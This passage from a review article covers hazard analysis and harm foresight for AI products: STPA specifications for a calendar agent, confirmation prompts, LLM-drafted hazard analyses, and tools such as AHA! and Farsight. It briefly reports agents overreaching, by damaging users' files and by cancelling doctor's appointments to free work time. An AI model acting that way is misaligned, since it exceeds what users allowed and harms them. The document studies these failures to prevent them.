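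- Notification emails contain only the essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user explicitly authorises it.
- Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly notifies all the other attendees.

A language model may or may not follow such sentences. The team therefore turns each into a specification, a rule precise enough for separate software to check. The first treats every event's details as private to people who are not attending it, and anything derived from those details is at least as private. One way to write the rule is that for every call `send_email(r, m)`, and for every event x from which the message m draws information,

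r ∈ attendees(x), or the user has released x.

Bob is attending only the meeting, so the email may give him its title but not the medical appointment's. The second specification requires the agent to call `send_email` once for every attendee directly after each `update_event`.

Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four tiers:

- A **blocklist** forbids certain flows outright, such as private data going into an email.
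- A **mustlist** makes others compulsory, such as the notifications after a change.
- An **allowlist** lets safe actions proceed without asking, such as the first notification to each attendee.
- **Confirmation** leaves unclear or high-stakes cases to the user, such as whether to include a private detail.

Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply the rules, so enforcement would not depend on the model following them. The software would need labels that mark data as private or public, outputs as verified or untrusted, and tools as able to read, write or both. The team proposes making these labels compulsory in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

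Designers can check the two specifications against the four types of unsafe control action. An email is a single event, so the fourth type applies only if the whole round of notifications counts as one action.

| Type | Unsafe use of `send_email` | Do the specifications prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent moves the meeting and tells nobody; Bob turns up at noon | Yes, the second does |
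| Given when unsafe | The email mentions the medical appointment | Yes, the first does, if the labels are right |
| Wrong time or order | The email goes out hours after the change | Only partly: the second fixes the order but sets no time limit |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent tells two of five attendees, or moves the meeting six times and sends six rounds of emails | It prevents the first case, but allows the second |

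The third row has two gaps between requirement and specification. The word "promptly" is missing from the specification. The second specification also applies to every call to `update_event`, including calls that fail, so the agent could announce a change that never happened.

Designers can then use the causal scenarios to find remedies. The appointment's title could reach the email because `list_events` gives the model every detail, when it only needs to know which hours are taken. Doshi's team suggests, as one option, hiding unrelated details before the model writes the email, which removes the hazard at its source. They also mention a cruder rule that would block all emails once the agent has called `list_events`. But the agent has to read the calendar to find a conflict, so this rule would also stop it from telling Bob about the new time. Privacy conflicts with timely notice here, and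 designers who do the analysis at least have to choose between them.

### How far the guarantees reach

The team tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. Its analyser searches all sequences of steps up to a set limit for one that breaks a requirement. The model covered the tools, the messages and their labels, and included a condition, `private_leak`, that becomes true when private data reaches an unauthorised tool. The analyser quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants.

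This is stronger evidence than a series of successful test runs, because the search is exhaustive within its limit. Doshi's team contrasts it with the common approach of having a second AI model screen the agent's actions. Screening makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule it out, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

But the Alloy result covers only a model of the agent, the tools in that model, and sequences up to the limit. The software to intercept real tool calls was still a plan when the paper appeared.

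The result also assumes correct labels. If the user types "moved because of my treatment" into the description of the work meeting, the first specification allows Bob to see it. Outside suppliers may label their tools carelessly or dishonestly, and Doshi and colleagues suggest that companies may have to restrict agents to trusted vendors. Derived information is even harder to handle because the meeting's new time depends on the medical appointment, so a strict reading of the first specification would make even "3 p.m." private. A looser reading would require a way to decide which influences count.

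A rule also cannot cover a hazard that nobody thought of. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who tells an agent, "Plan my day efficiently." The agent cancels doctor's appointments and family events to leave more time for work. If it notified everyone involved and revealed nothing private, it would satisfy both calendar specifications. To catch this hazard, the analysts would have had to list missed medical care as a loss. They would also need a different analysis if Bob had his own agent answering the emails.

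Doshi and colleagues restrict the method to narrow agents because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that can do anything. They also accept that the rules will reduce what an agent can do, and that some high-stakes work should not use agents at all. Within those limits the guarantee is valuable because a company could rule out a known kind of leak, although it would still have to search for unknown ones.

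### Asking the user to confirm

In the fourth tier, confirmation, the user becomes what STPA calls a controller, and the prompt is the feedback. The user can decide well only if the prompt contains the relevant facts and the user reads it.

The calendar agent's prompt failed the first condition because "Move it to 3 PM?" showed the user the new time but nothing about the email. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a new difficulty with agents, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line. A programmer who approves `python3 setup.py`, an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), is approving whatever code that file contains.

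The second condition fails through habituation, because people who repeatedly see the same kind of prompt stop paying attention to it. Research on phone permissions and browser warnings established this long before agents existed. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 agent users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make prompts go away. This sample is small and self-reported, but accident reports are consistent with it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. The collection includes only cases where something went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often careless approval leads to damage.

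*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared letting people set rules once with having them approve each action and with automatic review by a model. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and that their own rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than either alternative. People had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

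Salerno's team interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests from coding agents. The practitioners' decisions depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and the agent's environment. Time pressure affected how closely they examined requests. The researchers warn designers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. An agent that learned from approvals given out of fatigue would ask for permission less often, even for important actions.

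Doshi's proposal to ask the user only when a decision could lead to a loss is therefore sensible, but it depends on the earlier analysis having found the losses. The prompt also has to show the consequence. For example, the calendar agent must display the email, with the private detail highlighted, before the user agrees to anything.

A hazard analysis should count a confirmation prompt as a weak control. In an FMEA, a higher detection rating means a failure is less likely to be caught. The evidence on how people answer prompts suggests a much higher rating than a team might give if it relied on the user to catch the failure at the prompt.

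### Having a language model do the analysis

STPA is laborious. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions, one of each of the four types per control action, and 320 causal scenarios. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the losses, hazards and control structure diagram for an aircraft braking system from the *STPA Handbook*, then had it draft 50 unsafe control actions and 50 causal scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five wrong. They judged 49 of the scenarios correct and useful.

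The second figure, 98%, overstates GPT-4o's performance. The prompt included hazards from other systems in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those systems. The judges marked all 22 correct and useful, including one about a satellite communication error that interrupts the collection of scientific data, which has nothing to do with aircraft brakes. If those 22 were marked wrong, the score would fall to 54%. The researchers also acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen the example in training, because the handbook is public.

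Earlier results were mixed. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites one study in which 64% of a model's answers contained something useful and another in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions. With a related method used in chemical plants, 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Newer models may well do better, but these figures measure only how much of the output is right. A hazard analysis also fails when it leaves out a hazard, and a new product has no complete list of hazards to compare the output with.

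Different models also list very different numbers of hazards. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The software made each model consider all four types of unsafe control action for every control action, so much of the difference probably came from how many controllers and control actions the models identified. A team using only GPT-4o would not have known that another model would list four times as many, though a longer list may contain more padding.

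Tetteh's team argues that a tool like this needs its own hazard analysis, and used STPA to produce one. The hazards included failing to record the tool's prompts to the model and issuing a report with unresolved errors. The team used these hazards to derive principles for the tool, and built automatic checks for faults such as vague wording and unverified safety standards. Adding 21 task-specific principles raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

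Such checks can find a vague constraint, but they can't show whether an important hazard is missing. The researchers had no independent ratings from safety engineers to compare with their scores. In an early test, stronger principles appeared to make the tool identify more of its own hazards, but the researchers report that this effect disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled settings.

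Siddique argues that an AI draft can make human reviewers worse at finding hazards. The draft influences what kinds of hazard they look for, and checking it leaves less time for independent searching. Reviewers may doubt a hazard that the AI did not mention, and managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the work. Siddique expects these effects to compound. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of the hazards and the AI finds 50%, independently of each other. Together they find 1 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 85%. Now suppose the engineer reads the draft first, and three of the effects each reduce the engineer's own share by a fifth. That share falls to 0.7 × 0.8³, or about 36%, and the combined total is 68%, slightly less than the engineer would have found alone.

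The same tool can therefore help or hurt, depending on when people see its analysis. Siddique recommends that people and AI analyse the system separately and then merge their results, or that people finish their own analysis before asking the AI for gaps. Language-model tools that suggest possible harms to designers may need the same precaution. The argument is theoretical, and the effect sizes are Siddique's estimates. An experiment could test it by giving engineers a system with known hazards and showing the AI's draft to half of them at the start and to the other half only after they had listed hazards themselves.

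## What surveys, interviews and workshops show about designers' foresight

Many design teams lack the training and time for a hazard analysis. A lighter option is harm envisioning, in which people list a planned product's possible harms in a structured way, alone, in a group or with a tool. They often do this in a workshop, using cards, questions or stories to get started. Evidence on how well it works comes from surveys and interviews about designers' habits, and from studies that collect the harms people name.

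### What people do in a workshop

Many workshop methods draw on value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing in the 1990s. Designers identify a product's direct and indirect stakeholders and the values each of them has at stake, such as privacy or independence. They then study how these people use similar technology and look for features that would support or damage those values. Designers of the calendar agent would identify the person left waiting for a cancelled call as a stakeholder from the start.

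Friedman and David Hendry's Envisioning Cards (2012) break this approach into short exercises. A group picks a card on a theme such as stakeholders, long-term effects or widespread use, and spends a few minutes on the activity printed on it. With a card on widespread use, the group might list what would change if everyone in a city had the product.

In Microsoft's harm modelling, the team describes the product, its uses and its stakeholders, then works through a fixed list of harm types, including physical and emotional injury, loss of access to opportunities such as jobs or credit, loss of privacy, and damage to democratic institutions. For each type that might apply, the team rates how severe the harm would be, how many people it would reach, how likely it is and how often it would occur. The list makes it harder to forget a whole category of harm, but a team can complete it without learning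 much about its own product.

Speculative fiction exercises have the opposite strengths. In Black Mirror brainstorming, named after the television series, designers invent an episode in which their product leads to disaster. For an episode about a video feed, they have to choose a victim and decide what happens to her, in what order, and why she keeps watching.

Diefenbach, Stoll and Ullrich (2025), in *Critical Foresight of Human-Computer Interaction*, reviewed about 150 sources and found 40 methods that people could use to anticipate the ethical or social harms of new technology. They sorted them into five clusters:

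| Cluster | Methods | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative and critical design | 19 | invent futures, objects or misuses to provoke discussion | Black Mirror brainstorming |
| Technology assessment | 9 | evaluate a technology's effects on society, sometimes with stakeholders | ethical technology assessment |
| Scenario planning | 7 | work out several possible futures and how to respond | futures wheel |
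| Combined frameworks | 3 | use several foresight methods together | threatcasting, for cyber threats |
| Crowdsourced prediction | 2 | pool many people's forecasts of one outcome | prediction markets |

Their table rates 11 of the 40 methods as needing few resources, and nine of these are from speculative and critical design. Eight of the nine forms of technology assessment need a lot of time or expertise. A design team with little time will therefore mostly choose among methods that rely on its own imagination.

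Designers tend to be too hopeful when they imagine how a product will turn out. Diefenbach and colleagues point out that people protect ideas they see as their own, and that teammates confirm one another's expectations. The researchers recommend deliberately looking for negative or even dystopian outcomes, then rating how plausible and severe each one is. They have sketched a card-based method for doing this, called Cassandra.

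The review compares what the methods require and what they aim to find, but it has no figures on how often any of them identified a harm that later happened. Prediction markets allow this kind of check because participants trade contracts on a future event, and someone eventually has to settle whether it occurred. But a market can only estimate the likelihood of a harm if somebody has already written a contract about it.

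### A consequence-scanning session

Consequence scanning, which the British think tank Doteveryone published in 2019, is short enough for a team to repeat with each new feature. The team lists the intended and unintended consequences of the product or feature, then decides which positive ones to focus on and which ones to mitigate. It sorts the consequences it wants to mitigate into those it can act on itself, those it can only influence through others, and those it can only monitor.

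Suppose a pharmacy chain plans a chat assistant that answers questions about medicines. A product manager, a designer, a developer, a pharmacist and a customer support worker meet for an hour. They begin by silently writing possible consequences on sticky notes, so that the most senior person doesn't set the direction.

The participants easily name the intended consequence, which is that customers can get an answer at night when the shops are closed, but they take longer to name unintended ones. The pharmacist writes that a parent may ask about a dose without mentioning that it is for a child, and get the adult dose. The support worker points out that families share tablet computers, so a daughter might read her mother's questions about antidepressants. The product manager expects customers to bring the assistant's answers to the counter and argue with the staff. The designer worries that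 people will ask the assistant about a symptom for weeks instead of seeing a doctor. The developer writes, "People will rely on it too much."

The team can act on the first two by having the assistant ask who the medicine is for before it gives any dose, and by deleting the conversation when the user closes the window. Shop managers decide how many people work at the counter, so the team can only influence the third. It plans to monitor the fourth by counting users who keep returning with the same symptom, but the developer points out that deleting conversations will make this impossible. The team must now choose between the mother's privacy and a way to notice delayed treatment.

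The developer's note is too vague to act on. When the others ask who would rely on the assistant and when, the pharmacist suggests a case the team can test before release, in which a patient on blood thinners asks whether ibuprofen is safe, gets a reassuring answer and doesn't phone the pharmacy.

Most of the useful notes came from what someone in the group already knew. The pharmacist had met the parents, and the support worker had heard about the shared tablets. Nobody in the group used a screen reader or had trouble reading the language of the instructions, and nobody wrote a note about customers who do.

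### How often designers look for harm

Designers have plenty of methods to choose from. *What 96 Designers Taught Us About Harm* (2025) cites one collection of 63 ethical design methods and another of 87, which its compiler narrowed to six quick tools. All 63 methods in the first collection were meant for practitioners, but nearly half had appeared in scholarly journals, often behind paywalls.

The article reports an online survey, conducted in May and June 2023, of 96 American designers who had at least three years' experience and worked in-house on products for customers. Of these, 39 felt very or extremely confident they could identify potential harm from their work, and 20 had little or no confidence. But 45 thought considering harm was only slightly easy or not easy at all for designers. Fifty said their teams discussed ethics and harm only occasionally or never, and four said their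 teams did so daily.

Respondents could select several barriers. The most common was conflicting goals or priorities, with 65 mentions, then lack of time or resources with 61 and lack of knowledge or training with 57. One respondent said the burden of identifying harm fell disproportionately on women and under-represented groups, and described weighing the personal consequences of speaking up each time. When asked what would help, 70 respondents chose tools or checklists. Many tools already exist, so another one will probably change little unless somebody also gives the team time to use it and takes the results seriously.

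The survey measured confidence but did not test whether the confident designers were better at spotting harm. Extreme confidence was most common among the least experienced designers, and the researchers suggest they may have overestimated their ability. The respondents were unpaid volunteers from design forums and social media. People who care about harm were probably more likely to reply, so designers may discuss harm even less than the survey found.

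Interviews with academics around the same time gave similar results. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, all doing applied work that could lead to publicly used systems. All 20 said researchers should consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen their own work produce some, yet none looked for them proactively. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on the subject, and four said they spent none.

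They typically reacted after the fact. One changed research topic after reading Reddit comments about a project video. Another released a demo of a language system, expecting little interest. The public sent it more than a million hostile test inputs, and the researcher spent nights debugging it.

Their reasons for not looking earlier were partly mistaken. Some trusted the university ethics board to catch problems, but these boards protect study participants, and American rules exclude effects on society from the boards' review. Others thought that good intentions made harm unlikely, or that their prototypes were too obscure to misuse. Many wanted guidelines or examples of past failures. In a related position paper, *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools*, Pang and Reinecke (2023) argue that such foresight is partly a creative task,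 which tools could support by supplying existing knowledge and the views of different stakeholders.

The interviews are a few years old and cover universities, where publication matters more than sales. Together with the survey, they still suggest that many harms go unforeseen because nobody looked for them. This diagnosis is more hopeful than Collingridge's, since a team can schedule an hour to look for harms even if it can't predict the future. But the diagnosis leaves open how much the team would find.

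### Teams with mixed roles

In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better structure helps teams find more potential harms. They first interviewed eight practitioners about how developers, product managers and designers work together. Developers usually wrote the technical plan, and their colleagues often couldn't understand it well enough to see where it might cause harm.

The team therefore built a web tool called AI LEGO. A developer describes the planned system in linked blocks, one for each stage of development, such as building the dataset, training and testing. A colleague in a non-technical role then goes through the blocks with a short checklist. At the dataset stage, for example, the checklist covers ethical concerns about data collection and handling. The full version also uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, to simulate how people the system might affect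 would react to the plan.

Eighteen practitioners took part in the experiment, in six teams of a developer, a product manager and a designer who did not know one another. Each developer wrote three plans, each for a different product, one in Google Docs and two in AI LEGO. The product manager and the designer then reviewed the plans separately, spending about 15 minutes on each. For the Google Docs plan, they had a table version of Microsoft's harm modelling to fill in.

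| Tool | Harms named per reviewer (mean) | Likelihood (median, 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs with harm modelling | 1.9 | 2 |
| AI LEGO with the checklist only | 3.7 | 3 |
| AI LEGO with the checklist and simulated people | 5.6 | 3.25 |

The differences in the number of harms were statistically significant, and so was the rise in likelihood from Google Docs to either version of AI LEGO. The harms were no more severe. With only 12 reviewers, the study could have missed smaller effects.

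It is also unclear which part of AI LEGO helped. Reviewers complained of jargon and uneven structure in the Google Docs plans, but not in the AI LEGO ones. Some of the gain may therefore have come from clearer plans, which a team could produce with a good template. One designer was wary of the simulated people because she could not judge whether their concerns were true or important without doing her own research.

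Two of the researchers rated likelihood and severity without knowing which tool had produced each harm. Their first ratings agreed only moderately, and they settled the differences through discussion. A rating of "likely" means that two people with experience in responsible AI found the harm believable, which doesn't establish whether it will happen.

Wu and colleagues adapted the product descriptions from real cases in the AI Incident Database, removed the names, and checked that the participants did not know the cases. Because the harm that actually occurred was on record for every product, the researchers could have counted how many reviewers named it, which would have been a better test. They instead measured the number, likelihood and severity of the harms reviewers listed, so a reviewer could score well with six believable harms and still miss the one that occurred.

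### Whose imagination counts

In AI LEGO, practitioners imagine the harms other people might suffer. Some researchers think practitioners are the wrong group to ask. The argument for relying on trained people is that they understand the system, know what it could do under unusual conditions and can change it. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, a 2026 article about a tool for predicting diabetes from genetic data, follows this approach. It uses an assessment process called Z-Inspection, in which experts from several disciplines write scenarios describing the system's aim, the people involved, what they expect and how they interact.

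Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, argue for asking the public because laypeople can foresee side effects in everyday life that experts overlook. They cite research showing that expert foresight is prone to bias. Their pilot study offers some support. Participants found it so hard to imagine characters unlike themselves that the researchers had to rewrite the task, and designers presumably have the same difficulty.

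In the main study, residents of European Union countries wrote short stories about harm from generative AI in the news. Each story was about 300 words, took place five years in the future in the writer's own society, and had a setting, characters and a plot. The researchers blocked pasting to discourage people from using a chatbot to write the story. They collected 156 stories and removed 20 that were off topic and 17 that looked machine-written or hurried. The remaining 119 came from 35 news consumers, 41 people with experience in jobs such as journalism, marketing or creative writing, and 43 people who worked in information technology.

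All three groups wrote about misinformation, job losses and worse journalism. The news consumers raised most of the harms to well-being, such as addiction or depression after harassment with fake images. Participants rarely mentioned hacking, and those who did were mostly technology workers, the group that also wrote about losing control of AI. The writers and journalists concentrated on the quality of the media.

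These differences are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers told each group to write about a main character from that group. The news consumers therefore wrote about news consumers, and a story about someone reading the news at home naturally turns to that person's feelings, whoever writes it. To tell whether the differences came from the writers or the characters, the researchers would have needed to have some of the technology workers write about consumers too.

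*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States, recruited to balance ethnic groups, ages and sexes. Participants read about two fictional systems, one much like today's generative AI and a more powerful one five to ten years away. They listed possible uses and chose the one that AI would change most. For that use, they described the harm that misuse and poor performance could cause, and who would suffer most. They then listed the harms and benefits of never developing it, and decided whether developers should go ahead.

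For misuse, 35.3% of participants named social or psychological harms, such as manipulation, misinformation or damage to mental health. For poor performance, economic harm was the most common answer (33.6%), followed by physical harm (29.8%). These percentages are approximate because GPT-4 sorted three-quarters of the answers, and its agreement with the human coders was only moderate to substantial.

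Mun's team compared the answers with experts' lists. The participants added, or described in more detail, distrust of AI, distrust of institutions such as the medical profession, and stalled progress. The experts more often raised environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label training data. This is plausible, since users may have lost faith in a doctor themselves, but few have seen a data centre or met a data labeller.

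Some of the public's additions may be less new than they appear. Kieslich and colleagues note in their own review that one of the expert lists, by Solaiman and colleagues, already had a heading for trustworthiness and autonomy. The experts were also surveying generative AI as a whole, while each participant considered a single use. The participants may therefore have only added detail to a known category, but a design team needs that detail. A designer can draw specific screen changes from the example of a patient who stops believing her doctor after a wrong diagnosis, but can do little with the word "trustworthiness" alone.

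The study also found that naming harms may not change many minds. In the end, 83% of participants wanted their chosen use developed. The best predictor of this decision was how harmful they thought going without the technology would be. Their ratings of the harm from misuse and poor performance were only weakly associated with the decision, and that association could have been due to chance. A product team, which has more invested in going ahead, could easily behave the same way.

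Neither study fully tests whether it helps to ask affected people, because both recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. These participants tend to be comfortable with technology, and a particular product may not affect them. In the Allegheny County example, asking affected people would have meant asking families with experience of child welfare investigations. They might have known about errors in their own records that neither the designers nor a random sample of Americans could have guessed.

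In a later study, *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), 106 Americans wrote stories about good and bad outcomes of personal chatbots and explained how the stories related to their values. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), laypeople read a ready-made story about a harm and suggested who could prevent it and how. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) and *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) use a language model to write the stories. In the 2026 study, the model also rewrites each story as if a new law were in force, such as a duty on news publishers to provide tools for identifying AI-written articles. Using a model makes it easy to produce many scenarios, but they no longer draw on what people know from their own lives, which was the main reason for asking the public.

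*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) instead gives participants a simplified version of STPA. Its running example is a city that uses an algorithm to help decide who receives benefits. Participants look for ways the safeguards could fail, such as a human reviewer being under too much pressure to check the algorithm's decisions. This division of labour seems promising because STPA supplies a systematic set of questions, and people who have dealt with a benefits office may know the answers better than a safety engineer does.

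Researchers will soon be able to check some of the public's predictions, because the European stories from 2023 are set in 2028 and Mun and colleagues have published all their participants' answers. Checking them will be difficult. Kieslich's team asked for plausible stories, not forecasts, and a story in which fake news spreads before an election is bound to match some real event. Graders would have to select the stories specific enough to test. They would also need predictions that designers made at the same time about the same products to determine whether designers or the public have better foresight.

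## User studies of tools that generate possible harms

Workshop participants can identify only the harms they know about or can imagine. Since 2023, researchers have built tools that use a language model to suggest harms a team might otherwise miss. In user studies of these tools, researchers have counted the harms people list, had raters judge whether the harms are believable, and asked users which tool they prefer. These measures don't show whether the harms later occur.

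### Crossing stakeholders with malfunctions

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presented one of the first such tools, whose name stands for "Anticipating Harms of AI". The user describes a planned system, and the tool creates a matrix with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each way the system might go wrong. The researchers listed the stakeholders for hiring software themselves, including the applicant, the applicant's family, the hiring manager and future applicants. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, used this list as an example when suggesting stakeholders for other systems.

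The 16 columns cover every combination of four two-way distinctions. An error is a false positive or a false negative, happens once or repeatedly, and is either egregious or of unspecified severity. The fourth distinction is whether the tool specifies a kind of harm, such as financial strain, or leaves it open.

Each cell produces a vignette, a short fictional scene without an ending. In one for a content filter, the reader imagines being a social media user whose harmless post the system marks as toxic, and the text stops after "you may be harmed because". Three crowd workers complete each vignette, and GPT-3 completes it three times.

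Buçinca's team tried this on systems for hiring, loan applications, disease diagnosis, content moderation and monitoring employees' messages. The team collected 4,113 answers and judged only 7% of them not meaningful. But an answer counted as meaningful if it made sense, described a harm and fitted the scenario, and the team had already sent back about 40% of the crowd workers' responses, some of which were gibberish.

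People and GPT-3 described different kinds of harm depending on the type of error. More answers concerned the demeaning of social groups when the content filter missed toxic posts, and more concerned lost jobs and other opportunities when it flagged harmless ones. Answers about repeated errors described much the same kinds of harm as answers about single errors. The researchers suspect this is because the two vignettes differed by little more than a plural ("a post" or "posts"). The tool added little about harms that build up over time, which are also the harms that research on interfaces covers least.

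The crowd and GPT-3 each produced about the same number of types of harm per stakeholder, and their combined answers covered more. For message monitoring, the crowd averaged 13.7 types, GPT-3 14.1, and the two combined 19.2. But the combined set had six answers per vignette instead of three, so it would probably have covered more types even if all six had come from the crowd.

The team then interviewed nine people with expertise in responsible AI, seven of them from one large technology company. Each brainstormed harms alone and then looked through the tool's output. All nine found sensible harms they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the content moderators, whose work is very stressful. But the tool produced about 820 answers per system, and at 30 seconds each, reading them would take nearly seven hours. One participant thought the length of the list might persuade an executive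 to pay for more legal staff. Others feared that teams would paste the output into an assessment without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using the tool mainly as a second check, after a team has done its own thinking.

The columns of AHA!'s matrix list malfunctions, so, like FMEA, it misses harms from systems that work as intended. For example, a video feed that keeps a teenager awake until three in the morning may be doing what its makers intended. The matrix also leaves out deliberate misuse. A later tool, *ECHO* (2025), keeps the matrix but pairs stakeholders with types of AI bias. People and language models read the resulting vignettes and pick the harms from a fixed set of answers.

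### Suggestions while a developer writes a prompt

Many people now prototype an AI product by writing a prompt, a set of instructions for an existing language model. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) spoke to ten such people at Google. Six had no expertise in responsible AI, and none of those six usually thought about harm while prototyping. The researchers therefore built a tool that appears inside the program where people write prompts.

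Farsight first displays a small warning symbol that shows how many news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public incident repository, resemble the prompt. To find them, Farsight converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts get similar numbers, and compares it with the embeddings of more than 3,000 reports. Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with the headlines of the similar reports. The sidebar also lists uses that a language model has generated for the product, sorted into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses, with a possible harm for each.

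Developers can also open a tree diagram. Its root is a summary of the prompt, which branches into uses, then stakeholders, then harms. For a prompt that gives feedback on essays, one branch might go from teachers using it to mark homework, to students, to the loss of personal comments. The developer can edit, delete or add entries, rate the severity of harms, and have the model generate more branches.

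Farsight's warning symbol is based on how closely a prompt resembles past incidents, so a dangerous product with no precedent might not trigger it. The tool also analyzes the prompt but not the interface, so the developer would have to add interface details by hand, such as whether a calendar agent drafts cancellations or sends them immediately.

*RiskLens* (2026) describes two other tools from this period. BLIP collects online articles about the undesirable consequences of digital technology, then summarises and sorts them so that researchers can look for consequences relevant to their projects. ExploreGen generates possible uses of an AI technology, which can include uses nobody has tried, and classifies each by its risk level under the European Union's AI Act. A successor, RiskRAG (2025), combines ExploreGen with incident reports and with risks that developers have described for other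 models.

All these tools depend on people being willing to use them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) focuses on practitioners who see no need for responsible AI work, and tries to engage them with memorable "sticky stories" about harm.

### The Farsight experiment

In one of the more careful tests, Wang's team evaluated Farsight with 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers and nine product managers. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms of an email summariser without help. They then had 25 minutes to list the harms of a toxic-text classifier with a tool, and another ten minutes to do the same for an article summariser without a tool. Two-thirds then used a different tool to list the harms of a maths tutor.

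The tools were Farsight, a light version without the tree diagram, and a written guide that combined Microsoft's harm modelling with a published list of harm types. This gave six conditions, with seven people in each:

| Tool for the toxic-text classifier | Tool for the maths tutor |
|---|---|
| Farsight | Written guide |
| Farsight | None (shorter session) |
| Light version | Written guide |
| Light version | None (shorter session) |
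| Written guide | Farsight |
| Written guide | Light version |

The two summarisers are similar products, so the change from one to the other in the number of harms participants listed unaided indicates what they had learned. The average rose by 2.42 after they used Farsight and by 3.00 after they used the light version, and both increases were statistically significant. It fell by 0.14 after they used the written guide.

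Practice alone probably doesn't explain the gains, since those who used the guide had the same practice. But using the guide may have been worse than using no tool. Three of its users listed markedly fewer harms afterwards, and the researchers suspect it had tired them. Without a group that used no tool, it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from Farsight helping people and how much from the guide tiring them. The light version did at least as well as the full one on this measure, so the experiment gives no sign that people learn more by building the tree. Participants also assessed the second summariser right after using the tool, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts.

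Wang and colleagues also recorded how participants reasoned. At first, most started from technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more started from who would use the product and where, and those who had used the full version of Farsight were the most likely to begin considering indirect stakeholders and knock-on harms. For example, Farsight sometimes suggested that a human resources department might use the toxic-text classifier to screen job applicants. One participant reasoned from this that the classifier would wrongly reject more people from under-represented groups, undoing the company's efforts to hire them.

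While using a tool, participants listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. This result is less impressive because the count for Farsight included harms that the model had written and participants had only selected, which is easier than thinking of them.

Participants also found both versions easier to use than the guide. They were less keen on the incident headlines, which some thought irrelevant to their prompts. Some suggestions were far-fetched, such as that scammers might use the maths tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims, but one participant said such ideas helped them think beyond the obvious users.

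### What the raters' disagreement means

To assess the quality of the harms, seven raters scored all 989 for likelihood and severity on a scale of 1 to 4, with three raters for each harm. Four of the seven had co-written the paper, though the rating sheets did not show which tool, if any, a participant had used. The average scores did not change significantly with any tool, and Wang's team concluded that Farsight increased the number of harms participants identified without changing their quality.

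The raters disagreed too much to support the claim about quality. The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that they will sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each rater calls 60% of harms "likely". If they chose independently, both would say "likely" in 36% of cases and "unlikely" in 16%, so p_e is 0.52. If they actually agree on 58.7% of cases, kappa is (0.587 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.14. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

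In the Farsight study, the average weighted kappa between pairs of raters was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Weighted kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as closer than a 1 and a 4. Averaging three raters' scores reduces the noise, but not enough. If kappa is roughly the reliability of one rater, then by a standard formula the average of n raters has a reliability of nκ / (1 + (n − 1)κ). With three raters, that is 0.33 for likelihood and 0.23 for severity. Reaching 0.8, a common target, would take about 25 raters per harm for likelihood and 40 for severity.

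The scores were so noisy, with 14 people per comparison, that Farsight could have made the average harm somewhat less likely or less severe without the study detecting it. The lack of a significant change therefore doesn't show that the quality stayed the same.

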